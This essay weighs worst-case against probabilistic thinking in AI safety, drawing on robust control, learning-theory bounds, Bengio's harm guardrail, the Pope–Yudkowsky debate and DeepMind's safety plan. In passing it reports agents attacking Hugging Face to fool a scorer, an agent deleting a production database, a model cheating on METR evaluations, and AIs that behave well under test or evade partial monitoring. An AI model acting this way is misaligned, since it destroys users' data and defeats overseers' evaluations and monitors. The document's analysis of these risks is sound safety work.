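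Chaos therefore limits an AI mainly in tasks that need precise long-range forecasts. This limit doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be only slightly better than we are. One commenter imagines an AI that imitates ten trillion unusually smart people working together at 100 times human speed. Such an AI wouldn't be omniscient, but it would still be dangerous to anyone facing it.

The commenters also argue that it is hard to know in advance which complex systems a superintelligence could model, which is a good reason to follow Yudkowsky's advice and not let a safety argument depend on such guesses. But some limits are much better supported than others. An AI with no information about a random 128-bit key has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of guessing it on a single try, however clever the AI is, though it could still steal the key or persuade somebody to reveal it. Limits that rest on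 the difficulty of a mathematical problem are less certain. There is hardly any evidence that an AI could never talk a guard into opening a door.

### Loose bounds in control engineering

Engineers who design a controller, such as an autopilot, have to decide what to rule out. They never know exactly how the machine will behave, so they calculate how large the errors in their model of it can be before the system becomes unstable, meaning that small disturbances grow instead of dying away. *Robust control* is the study of controllers that keep a system stable despite such errors.

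Suppose two uncertain components form a loop. A signal leaves component 1, passes through a link that multiplies it by 0.01, and enters component 2. It then returns to component 1 through a link that multiplies it by 10. Let *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ be the factors by which the errors in the two components multiply the signal. One trip round the loop multiplies it by

10 × *δ*₁ × 0.01 × *δ*₂ = 0.1*δ*₁*δ*₂.

If this product reaches 1, the signal can sustain itself and the loop is unstable. That requires *δ*₁*δ*₂ = 10, so the loop is stable if both errors are smaller than √10, or about 3.16.

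Now suppose an engineer ignores that each error stays inside its own component. The worst case then includes an error that cannot occur, one that connects the output of the stronger link directly to its input. This link multiplies signals by 10, so an error of 0.1 is enough to make the loop unstable. The engineer can therefore certify the system only for errors below 0.1, although it tolerates errors more than 30 times as large.

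In matrix form, the two links are

*M* = [0, 10; 0.01, 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The limit that ignores structure is 1/*σ*(*M*), where *σ*(*M*) is the largest factor by which *M* can stretch a vector, in this case 10. The exact limit is 1/*μ*(*M*), where *μ*(*M*) is the *structured singular value*. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it as 1 divided by the size of the smallest error that has the permitted structure and makes the loop unstable. Here it is about 0.316.

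| Strength of the two links | Limit on errors, ignoring structure | Limit on errors, using structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.316 and 0.316 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 10 and 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 and 0.0001 | 0.001 | 3.16 |

All three loops tolerate the same errors, because one trip round each multiplies a signal by the same amount. But the simple limit can be too strict by any factor, depending on how unequal the links are. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell and MIT, similarly warned that methods based on *σ* can severely overstate what a design needs.

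John Doyle introduced *μ* to deal with this problem, and Doyle, Wall and Stein named it in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty* (1982). Ignoring structure can make an analysis "arbitrarily conservative", but Doyle's *Analysis of feedback systems with structured uncertainties* also describes the opposite mistake of testing the errors one at a time, which can make it "arbitrarily optimistic". If *δ*₂ is 0 in the example, no signal gets round the loop, however large *δ*₁ is, so an engineer who tested each component separately would conclude that the system tolerates errors of any size.

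Engineers can often bring the simple limit closer to the exact one by measuring some of the signals in different units. If they measure the signals at component 2 in units about 32 times smaller, both link strengths become 0.316, and the simple limit rises to 3.16. The machine hasn't changed, so the original limit of 0.1 was partly a result of the choice of units. According to Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, the best choice of units gives the exact limit for up to three separate errors of this kind. With four or more, the limit may still be too strict, and they know of no method that always finds the exact one.

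An analysis can safely rely on structure only if the structure is real. The lecture notes *Theory of Robust Control* stress that a controller that is stable for one set of errors is not, in general, guaranteed to be stable for any other set. A designer of AI systems who assumes that any part may secretly cooperate with any other is like an engineer who ignores structure, and will probably reject designs that would work. But an analysis that assumed separate agents would have failed for the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents found a way to communicate.

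### An optimal controller with no safety margin

A controller can also be fragile because it is optimal for a model that is slightly wrong. In the 1970s, engineers knew how to design an optimal controller for a machine whose behaviour follows linear equations. If the controller could measure the machine's full state, it had a guaranteed safety margin. For instance, it would keep the machine stable even if the motor was just over half as strong as the model assumed.

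A controller often has only a few noisy measurements, so it has to estimate the rest of the system's state. The standard method, called LQG control, combines the best estimates with the best response to them. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that this method guarantees no safety margins.

Doyle proved this with a machine that has two state variables, one input and one measurement. Let *q* be how heavily the designer penalizes deviations from the target compared with control effort, and let *s* be the strength of the random disturbances. The system becomes unstable if the input is stronger than the model assumes by more than the fraction

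1 / [(2 + √(4 + *q*)) × (2 + √(4 + *s*))].

If *q* and *s* are both 1, an input that is 6% too strong makes the system unstable. If both are 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough. Doyle noted that engineers had often treated higher values as a way to make a system less sensitive to errors, but in this example they make it more sensitive.

The LQG controller is an ideal optimizer if its model is exactly right, since no other controller could then do better on average. Testing it only against that model would reveal no fault. Doyle concluded that designers have to check each controller's margin separately. He also suggested giving up some optimality by designing the estimator as though the machine had extra disturbances.

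### The price of robustness

Allowing for every possible error can make a design expensive. Suppose a machine contains a stack of 100 metal parts, and each part may be up to 1 mm thicker or thinner than it should be. In the worst case the stack is 100 mm too tall, so an engineer who wants a guarantee has to leave a gap of 100 mm. But if the errors are independent and average zero, they will mostly cancel out. A standard inequality for *n* such errors gives

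P(total error ≥ *t*) ≤ e^(−*t*²/2*n*).

For *n* = 100, the right-hand side is 0.1% when *t* is about 37. A gap of 37 mm is therefore enough at least 99.9% of the time.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim developed a similar idea in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The designer chooses a number, Γ, and their method finds the best plan that still works if any Γ of the *n* uncertain quantities take their worst values at once. With Γ = 0 the plan ignores uncertainty, and with Γ = *n* it allows for the full worst case. If the errors are independent and symmetric, each requirement of the plan fails with probability at most e^(−Γ²/(2*n*)), even though more than Γ of the quantities may vary. The designer can then compare how much each increase in Γ worsens the plan's performance with how much it reduces the risk of failure.

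The formula improves more on the worst case when there are more errors. With 10,000 parts, the gap for a 0.1% risk is about 372 mm, which is under 4% of the worst case. With ten parts, the formula gives nearly 12 mm, which is more than the worst case of 10 mm and so adds no information.

When errors are correlated, the gap has to be much closer to the worst case. Suppose ten machines each make ten of the 100 parts, and each machine makes all its parts either 1 mm too thick or 1 mm too thin, with equal probability. About once in 1,024 stacks, all ten machines make thick parts and the stack is 100 mm too tall. To limit the risk to 0.1%, the engineer needs a gap of 80 mm. If one machine makes all the parts, a gap of 37 mm is too small half the time. Copies of one AI model tend to share faults, so they are more like parts from one machine.

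In the *scenario approach*, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed for control design, the designer draws many random cases and chooses the best design that works in all of them. In this example, an engineer could measure the total error in 6,905 stacks and make the gap as large as the biggest one. The chance that more than 0.1% of future stacks won't fit is then at most

0.999^6,905 ≈ 0.1%.

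Designs with more adjustable settings need more samples. If the parts' errors are independent and each is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1 mm, the biggest total will typically be about 22 mm. The earlier formula gives a larger figure, 37 mm, because it also covers less favourable distributions.

This method works even if the errors within a stack aren't independent, as long as the stacks are a random sample of the ones the engineer will build later. A fault that affects one stack in 10,000 has about a 50% chance of not appearing in the sample. The guarantee allows for this, since it permits failures in up to 0.1% of stacks, but an engineer who can't tolerate any failures needs a stronger guarantee.

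Neither method protects against someone who chooses the errors. A saboteur would make every part 1 mm too thick, and an AI that recognized a test could behave well in all 6,905 samples and badly afterwards. Probabilities therefore suit blunders better than deliberate attacks, unless the designer has evidence about how likely an attack is.

### Vacuous bounds in learning theory

Researchers who study machine learning have a similar problem. They would like to prove that a model which does well on its training data will also do well on new data. Suppose training picks one of *K* possible models using *n* independent examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

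error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(ln *K* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*].

This formula holds for all *K* models at once, including any that training would never pick. For a small neural network with a million parameters of 32 bits each, *K* is 2 to the power of 32 million. With 60,000 examples, the last term is about 13.6. The formula then guarantees only that the network will be wrong on at most 1,360% of new cases, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

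No bound based only on the size of the network could do much better, because it would have to hold for every network of that size, including one that has memorized a set of images with random labels. A large network can do this, and it then makes no errors on its training data but does no better than chance on new images.

One remedy is to use evidence about the network that training actually produced. Suppose we can compress that network into a file of 8,000 bits, using a method we chose before seeing the data. There are at most about 2^8,000 such files, so with *δ* = 1% the last term falls to about 0.22. If the compressed network makes no errors in training, it will be wrong on at most 22% of new cases. This bound is still loose, but it shows that the network does better than guessing on a task with two equally common answers.

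Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy (2017) used a related method to compute non-vacuous bounds for small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) later used compression to compute non-vacuous bounds for language models with nearly a billion parameters. As with the structured singular value, these bounds improved because researchers used more information about the system.

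Even a good bound on average error may not be much use for safety. It covers new cases of the same kind as the training data, but a user may give an AI agent a very different task. Average error can also be low even if a rare error is disastrous.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before an agent takes it. The guardrail calculates an upper bound on the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

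Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions of risk, the result may be too low because the correct member may be in a minority. If it always uses the most pessimistic prediction, it can't underestimate the risk, but one member who expects disaster from everything can veto every action. The researchers therefore take into account how plausible each theory is given the data.

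One of their results is

P(harm) ≤ max over theories of [plausibility × predicted chance of harm] / (*δ* × prior of the true theory),

where the *prior* is how plausible the guardrail considered the theory before it saw any data. The result holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Suppose *δ* is 5% and the prior of the true theory is 1%. If a theory with a plausibility of 10% predicts a 10% chance of harm, the limit is at least 0.01/0.0005 = 20. The guardrail has then proved that the probability of harm is at most 2,000%, or perhaps more. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this bound can be far above 1.

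In the stronger result, the guardrail discards the least plausible theories and uses the most pessimistic prediction among the rest. It ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps each one whose plausibility is at least a fraction *α* of the combined plausibility of itself and those ranked above it. The guarantee requires *α* to be less than *δ* times the prior of the true theory, which is 0.0005 in this example. The resulting bound on the probability of harm never exceeds 100%, but it can easily reach it. A theory with a plausibility of only 1 in 1,000 is kept, and if it predicts certain harm, the guardrail blocks the action.

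Designers also have to know how low the prior of the true theory might be. If they divide the prior equally among a million theories, *α* has to be below 0.00000005, so the guardrail has to take some very implausible theories into account. The guarantee applies only if the true theory is included. Adding theories makes that more likely, but also makes the guardrail more cautious.

Another of their results avoids dividing by the prior. It assumes that the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, and it holds once the guardrail has enough data. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so designers can't use it to decide when to start trusting the guardrail.

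### How the guardrails performed

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options that give random rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion and ends the game, so seeking reward conflicts with staying safe. The average rewards depend on ten hidden values, each 0 or 1, which gives 1,024 possible theories. A game lasts at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games with each setting.

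*α* has to be below about 0.00005 for a 95% guarantee in this game. The guardrail rejected almost every action when *α* was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little, but when *α* was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, which has no such guarantee.

With a large *α*, the guardrail's bound was at least as high as the real risk much more often than the theorem promised. But the guardrail usually underestimated the danger when an action really had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, and overestimated it mostly when the action was less dangerous. The overall rate can therefore make a guardrail look more reliable than it is for more dangerous actions.

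Even a guardrail with exact risk estimates needs a low threshold if the agent acts many times. If it allows a 10% risk on each of 25 turns, the agent may have a 93% chance of dying. To keep the total risk below 1%, it has to block every action with a risk above about 0.04%.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to give the guardrail evidence against theories that predict harm everywhere. They also expect to need neural networks to approximate the calculations, and ask how to keep the agent from learning to find loopholes in the estimates.

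An agent could also tamper with the records of harm. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well until the recording system fails. A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both theories. If the theory that predicts harm counts tampering as harm, the guardrail may stop the agent from tampering even though nobody has seen it before. Averaging over the theories could give that theory too little weight, so the extra caution is useful here.

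### Guaranteed safe AI

With their guardrail, Bengio and colleagues try to supply one part of a larger plan, set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The paper argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, as builders of other safety-critical systems do. The plan has a *world model*, which predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a *safety specification*, which defines the unacceptable effects, and a *verifier*, which checks that the AI won't cause them. The guarantee may be a probability instead of a certainty.

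The world model is probably the hardest part to get right. Doyle's controller was optimal in its model but became unstable when one number was 6% higher, and a model of how people will react to an AI's advice will have much larger errors than that. Developers can allow for these errors by including more possible worlds, but then the verifier may find that almost any action is harmful in at least one of them. Developers also need a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to produce the data about harm that their guardrail needs, and say that nobody yet knows whether the wider plan is achievable.

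They are more hopeful about checking particular actions than about proving that an AI is safe in every situation, because the number of possible situations is astronomical. The usefulness of such a check depends on the action. When Grigorev's agent proposed to destroy everything in the state file, a verifier could have compared that file with a list of the duplicates and blocked the command. It would have needed to model at most one company's cloud account, and it would have needed no theory of the agent's goals or intelligence. A verifier that had to decide whether a piece of medical advice would eventually harm someone would need to model a patient, and its bound would be much more likely to be wrong or close to 100%.

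## Does planning for a perfect optimizer misdirect safety work?

A company that spends its safety budget on a verifier can't spend the same money on backups. So a defence against a perfect optimizer can work and still be a bad purchase. For any defence,

net benefit = harm it prevents − harm it causes − harm the same money would have prevented elsewhere.

Critics of planning for a perfect optimizer claim that this number is often negative. The last term is large if ordinary failures are common and easy to prevent. The middle term matters too. Suppose a company's monitor is strict enough to catch a brilliant saboteur but also flags 1% of harmless actions. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day will set off about 100 false alarms daily. Reviewers who get used to dismissing them may well dismiss an alarm about a real accident.

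### Schneier's objections to worst-case thinking

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) described worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He was writing mainly about terrorism, and he made four objections to this way of thinking.

He complains that worst-case thinking covers only half of a cost-benefit analysis, because it concentrates on extreme but improbable risks. This objection applies to any safety rule based only on a worst-case bound. A company that never lets an agent delete anything will avoid Grigorev's accident but will also pay to store every file nobody needs.

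Schneier also thinks it begs the question, because it requires anyone who proposes an action to prove that the worst case is impossible. Nobody can prove that no AI will ever defeat a particular safeguard. But he adds that people who propose a change should have to justify it over the status quo, and giving an AI agent control of a company's servers is a change. On his view, the company should have to show that the benefits outweigh the likely harm, which is easier than proving that disaster can't happen.

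His third objection is that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it we might run short of power and fall into anarchy. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) similarly argues that the precautionary principle "offers no guidance at all". Likewise, a powerful AI might kill everyone, but people without one might fail to stop a deadly pandemic. The objection is weaker when designers have already decided to build a system and are only choosing between two versions of it, because they can imagine the same hostile agent in both.

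Finally, Schneier objects that worst-case thinking "validates ignorance" because it focuses on what we don't know and what we can imagine. This is a fair criticism of detailed stories about what a superintelligence would do, but a weaker one of the omnipotence test, which uses an extreme case to find flaws and makes no forecast. There is also no record of how AI systems much more capable than today's behave, so someone who relies only on what we know has to assume they will behave like current ones.

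All of this is consistent with Schneier's earlier praise of the security mindset. Someone who notices that he could paint SmartWater on another person's valuables has found a possible attack. To decide how much to spend on preventing it, he still has to estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do.

### How cautious estimates distort priorities

US regulators have long made cautious assumptions about health risks. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), describe how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the risk of cancer from pollution. It often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. To estimate the maximum risk to an individual, it assumed that somebody spent their entire life outdoors at the most polluted spot. When it used animal studies, it counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones.

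The exaggerations multiply, even if each assumption looks sensible. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and the assessors double the expected value of each, their estimate is 2⁵ = 32 times too high.

If every estimate were 32 times too high, regulators could still tell which risks were larger, but the amount of exaggeration varies. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine that substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. If the true risks are 2 and 1, the estimates are 4 and 10, so regulators will control B more strictly even though A is more dangerous.

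Looking only at the worst case can also lead someone to choose the greater risk. In another of their examples, a year's exposure to chemical A carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000. B's worst case is worse, but its average risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of A.

An AI company could make the same mistake with its safety budget. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance each year that its agents will blunder and cost it $20 million, for an expected loss of $2 million. A deliberate attack by an agent would cost $500 million, but the agent would have to want to attack, find a way and get past the monitors. If the company's best estimate is 10% for each of these steps, the chance of an attack is 0.1% and the expected loss is $0.5 million, a quarter of the expected loss from blunders. If cautious staff put each step at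 50%, the chance rises to 12.5% and the expected loss to $62.5 million, about 31 times the expected loss from blunders.

Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend using the average of the possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the cautious staff are right. The chance of an attack is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 12.5% = 1.34%,

and the expected loss is $6.7 million, more than three times the loss from blunders. A company can therefore have good reason to worry more about the attack without treating the worst case as certain.

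It might still be right to deal with blunders first. If $1 million could either halve the losses from blunders or reduce the risk of an attack by a tenth, spending it on blunders would save $1 million a year, compared with $0.67 million for spending it on preventing attacks.

Some people would give much more weight to a disaster from which humanity couldn't recover than its death toll suggests. Nichols and Zeckhauser discuss a similar argument about cancer, which many people consider an especially bad way to die. They answer that policy makers can give more weight to preventing cancer deaths, but shouldn't exaggerate how likely the deaths are.

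Their real example is the EPA's 1985 decision to tighten the limit on lead in petrol. Critics feared this would increase the amount of benzene, which causes cancer. The evidence about lead came from people exposed to roughly normal levels, whereas the benzene estimate came from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the usual concentration. The EPA had also made far more cautious assumptions about benzene, so comparing the two estimates was misleading and could have prevented the stricter limit on lead.

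As with lead, we have records of the harm that AI agents' blunders do at current levels of ability. The harm from a near-perfect optimizer is an extrapolation, as the harm from benzene was. But developers are trying to make AI systems more capable, whereas nobody was planning to expose the public to 1,000 times as much benzene. This is a good reason to extrapolate, though it doesn't justify always choosing the most alarming extrapolation.

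Experts disagreed about how much the regulators exaggerated the risks. Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* reports that all the re-evaluations proposed by the late 1980s had lowered the estimated risks, generally by a factor of about 10. But in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration disputes that risk experts are overcautious.

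### Is training an AI like securing a computer?

Some AI safety researchers think the security mindset leads their field to work on the wrong problems. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), argues that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from computer security to apply well. For example, researchers can swap nearby layers of a language model and the model will work almost as well, but swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol will usually produce nonsense or create a security hole. Researchers can also double the size of a model without changing anything else, whereas a rocket with a fuel tank twice as big will explode.

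These examples show that neural networks tolerate many changes, but nobody chose those changes to break the networks. The examples are therefore weak evidence about how networks respond to deliberate attacks. KataGo, for example, was better at Go than any human, but it lost almost every game to a program trained to find its weaknesses.

Pope's better argument is that training has no opponent. Attackers will adapt to a security product that blocks 99% of new attacks until it blocks almost none, but nothing in the training process will adapt to defeat a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time. Pope therefore considers such a method very close to a full solution. Shlegeris's distinction between an AI that searches for escape routes and a training process that sometimes goes wrong supports this argument.

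How close it is depends on how often developers use the method and how much damage a failure does. If they train 50 powerful systems with the method and the failures are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one has bad values. Pope concedes that a catastrophic enough failure would create an adversary, the misaligned AI itself. One failure could then do far more damage than one faulty product in a batch of 100.

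Pope also accepts that users attack AI systems after release, but points out that ChatGPT doesn't try to trick itself into breaking its own rules. Humans aren't perfectly robust either, since pain or starvation could make even a very moral person act badly. He judges a person or an AI by whether they try to avoid situations that would corrupt their values. This is a reasonable standard for an AI that already has good values, but it doesn't help developers find out whether their AI has them.

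Alex Turner objects to a plan to make AI safe by building an evaluator and training the AI to find whatever the evaluator rates highest. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Suppose designers want diamonds and build an AI that cares only about how many diamonds a very intelligent person expects from its plan. This AI has a reason to look for plans that fool the person. An AI that cared about diamonds would have no such reason, because fooling someone doesn't produce diamonds. Turner thinks designers can aim for the second kind of AI, and then they won't need an evaluator that can withstand a search for every flaw.

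A simple calculation supports part of his argument. Suppose an evaluator greatly overrates one plan in a million. An AI that considers three plans at random will almost never come across such a plan. If it examines a billion and chooses the highest-rated one, it will find about 1,000 overrated plans and probably choose one of them. A thorough search is enough to cause this, even if the AI isn't hostile. Designers can therefore reduce the risk by not building an AI that searches every possible plan for the highest rating.

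But training affects which plans an AI considers, even if it considers only three. If developers have rewarded plans that only looked good, all three may be of this kind. Training might also instill a value for anything clear and shiny, so that the AI makes glass instead of diamonds. Turner's approach may be easier than building a perfect evaluator, because an AI's values don't have to give the right answer in every conceivable case. But developers still need to check whether they have instilled the right values, which requires an evaluation good enough to distinguish glass from diamonds.

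The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. The agents behaved much like the AI Turner warns about, since they tried to get a good rating by fooling the scorer. This supports his view that building such agents is a mistake. But developers had already built them, so at least some evaluators need to withstand a determined search.

### Pressure without hostility

Ben Pace defends the security mindset in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019). In most fields, a badly made product breaks or does something stupid, but Pace compares a flawed AI to a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers and waits for a chance to collapse.

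He also describes a prison whose inmates do maintenance work. If the guards start watching one office block, the inmates there will work harder, but those who were digging a tunnel will dig it in the next block instead. Pace argues that a partial understanding of an AI's reasoning can similarly make the AI more useful without making it more secure.

Suppose the prison has 20 rooms and the guards watch 10. They will see about half the accidents, which can happen in any room, but none of the tunnels if the inmates know which rooms are unwatched. Partial monitoring is therefore much more useful against accidents than against a well-informed adversary. Guards who thought only about accidents would have no reason to change which rooms they watch, but guards who also thought about tunnels could choose 10 rooms at random each day without telling the inmates. If a tunnel takes ten days to dig, they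 would then have a 99.9% chance of seeing the work in progress, for no more effort.

The prison comparison misleads in one respect, because prisoners want to escape before anyone gives them a job. Pope would ask why an AI should start out wanting to escape. A commenter under Pace's essay replies that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are mainly worried about "weird, extreme-state-instantiating, loophole-finding optimization", and that hostility is a likely result when developers get this badly wrong. Such optimization can also do harm without hostility, as when Mickey's broom floods the workshop.

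Another commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, agrees that developers should avoid creating a powerful adversary. He compares the task to achieving a very low rate of random failures, because a single failure could create an adversary that is hard to correct. He also hopes that AI systems will first fail in unexpected ways that aren't catastrophic, so that people learn what to look for. He says a method that works even if an AI suddenly becomes much more capable would be better, but would probably take more time and effort. Whether there is enough of either is, in his view, an empirical question.

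The two sides therefore disagree less than you would expect from their analogies. Pope notes that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating hostile intelligences and "just thinks it's much harder". If Pope is right, most of the money should go to ordinary improvements in training, but if Yudkowsky is right, those improvements will produce systems that look safe until they are capable enough to find what the developers missed.

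### What Google DeepMind left out

Google DeepMind's plan for safe AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, shows how one developer has divided its attention. Shah is its lead author and Turner is one of its core contributors. It describes four kinds of risk:

- *Misuse*, in which a user tells the AI to do harm.
- *Misalignment*, in which the AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend.
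- *Mistakes*, in which the AI does harm without realizing it.
- *Structural risks*, which come from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, with none of them clearly at fault.

The plan focuses on misuse and misalignment. One line of defence against misalignment treats the AI as an untrusted insider and uses monitoring and access control. The plan leaves out mistakes, such as an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The researchers argue that when there is no adversary, standard safety engineering can greatly reduce the risk, and should work as well for AI mistakes as for human ones. They are concerned only with harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity, which human mistakes very rarely cause.

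The accidents with deleted databases don't refute this, because none of them came close to that level of harm and ordinary precautions would have prevented several of them. But people had not taken those precautions. Anderson found the same problem in British banks, where designers had assumed the staff would use the equipment properly.

Safety engineering may also work less well for AI systems than for people, because copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 people each run a different part of a power grid, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of misreading an unusual signal. When the signal appears everywhere, about one of them will get it wrong. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one AI model do the same job, and there is a 0.1% chance that the model can't read the signal. The average number of mistakes is the same, but if one copy gets it wrong, they all do,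 and the whole grid may fail. Mistakes could therefore do severe harm more often than human experience suggests, especially if many companies use the same model.

Mistakes are also hard to separate from misalignment. OpenAI's agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was wrong, but they attacked because of a false belief about the scorer. The DeepMind researchers expect many cases to involve both, and recommend combining the measures for each kind of risk. This advice is sensible, but a developer who follows it has to address mistakes as well as misalignment.

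The plan doesn't aim to withstand arbitrarily capable AI either. The DeepMind researchers expect general capabilities to improve without large jumps as developers gradually add computing power and research effort. They therefore prepare for the next few steps and test their methods along the way. They acknowledge that progress could still be very fast in calendar time if AI systems speed up AI research.

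Later evidence suggests that even the next few steps may be hard to prepare for. METR couldn't get a robust estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated so often. A smooth rise in ability can also produce a sudden change in behaviour, as it did in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation. Developers therefore need a margin of safety, but it doesn't have to be infinite. The DeepMind researchers recommend giving testers extra advantages in tests for misuse, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real attackers may try harder than testers do. Developers could test for misalignment in the same way, by assuming an AI somewhat more capable or better informed than the one they have.

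### Preparing to recover

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for directing resources to resilience instead, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong and to recover from it. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few organizations, partly because this would create single points of failure. They consider catastrophic misalignment much more speculative than the other risks they discuss, and prefer policies that would help whether or not fears about superintelligence are justified.

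Recovery doesn't depend on a theory of the agent's goals. Amazon could restore Grigorev's database from a hidden copy regardless of whether the agent had deleted the original through malice or confusion.

But resilience is useful only if people survive the first disaster with the means to recover. The DeepMind researchers write that developers can't wait for severe harm before deciding how to prevent it. Shah's hope for small warnings also depends on luck, since the first serious failure may not be small. Even a very low probability of an irreversible disaster can therefore justify some spending on prevention, as the expected-loss calculation showed.

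Thinking about an adversary can also make recovery more reliable. If Grigorev had asked what a saboteur would destroy first, he might have noticed that one command could delete both his database and its automatic backups. Asking would have taken him a few minutes, and he wouldn't have had to believe that a saboteur was likely.

### Which measures help against both?

A safety measure is more worthwhile if it works against both blunders and adversaries, because its value then depends less on who is right about AI. The table compares some common measures.

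| Measure | Against blunders | Against a capable adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Limit the damage | Limit the damage unless the agent gains wider access |
| Backups the agent can't reach | Restore lost data | Restore destroyed data, but can't undo a theft |
| Delay before deletion | Gives people time to notice | Helps little if the agent hides the deletion |
| Staged deployment | Reveals common errors while few people are exposed | May reveal nothing if the agent waits |
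| Automatic check of each action | Catches errors that the checker doesn't share | Fails if the agent finds a weakness in the checker |
| Greater ability | Usually means fewer errors per action | Can make the adversary more dangerous |
| Search for hidden goals | Does little | May reveal the adversary before it acts |

Narrow permissions, which security engineers call *least privilege*, come closest to working against both. An agent that can only read a database can't delete it, whatever its goals or beliefs. The main drawback is inconvenience, since someone has to work out what each agent needs and change its permissions when its job changes. If the process is too annoying, people will give every agent full access, just as the bank managers gave both halves of a key to one engineer.

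Staged deployment is very good at revealing ordinary errors. Suppose a company first gives an agent to 1% of its customers, who use it for 50,000 tasks. If the agent makes a disastrous mistake in one task in 10,000, the trial has a 99% chance of revealing at least one. But a misaligned agent that is waiting for full release before it causes harm may make no such mistakes during the trial. The trial would still limit the damage if that agent acted early, but a trial without disasters is much stronger evidence against ordinary errors than against a hidden plan.

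The DeepMind researchers mention four remedies for mistakes: improving the AI's capabilities, deploying it in stages, checking its actions automatically and keeping it away from situations with extreme stakes. More capable agents make fewer errors, but if an agent has a bad goal, greater capability also helps it pursue that goal. A developer who thinks only about mistakes could therefore spend the whole safety budget on making a potential adversary stronger. Keeping an AI away from extreme stakes doesn't have this drawback, but it means giving up whatever the AI would have achieved there.

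After the accidents of 2026, the people involved mostly adopted measures that took little effort. Railway's delay on deletions helps mainly against mistakes. Grigorev now reviews plans and runs the commands himself, which also protects him from an agent's bad intentions, as long as he understands what he is approving.
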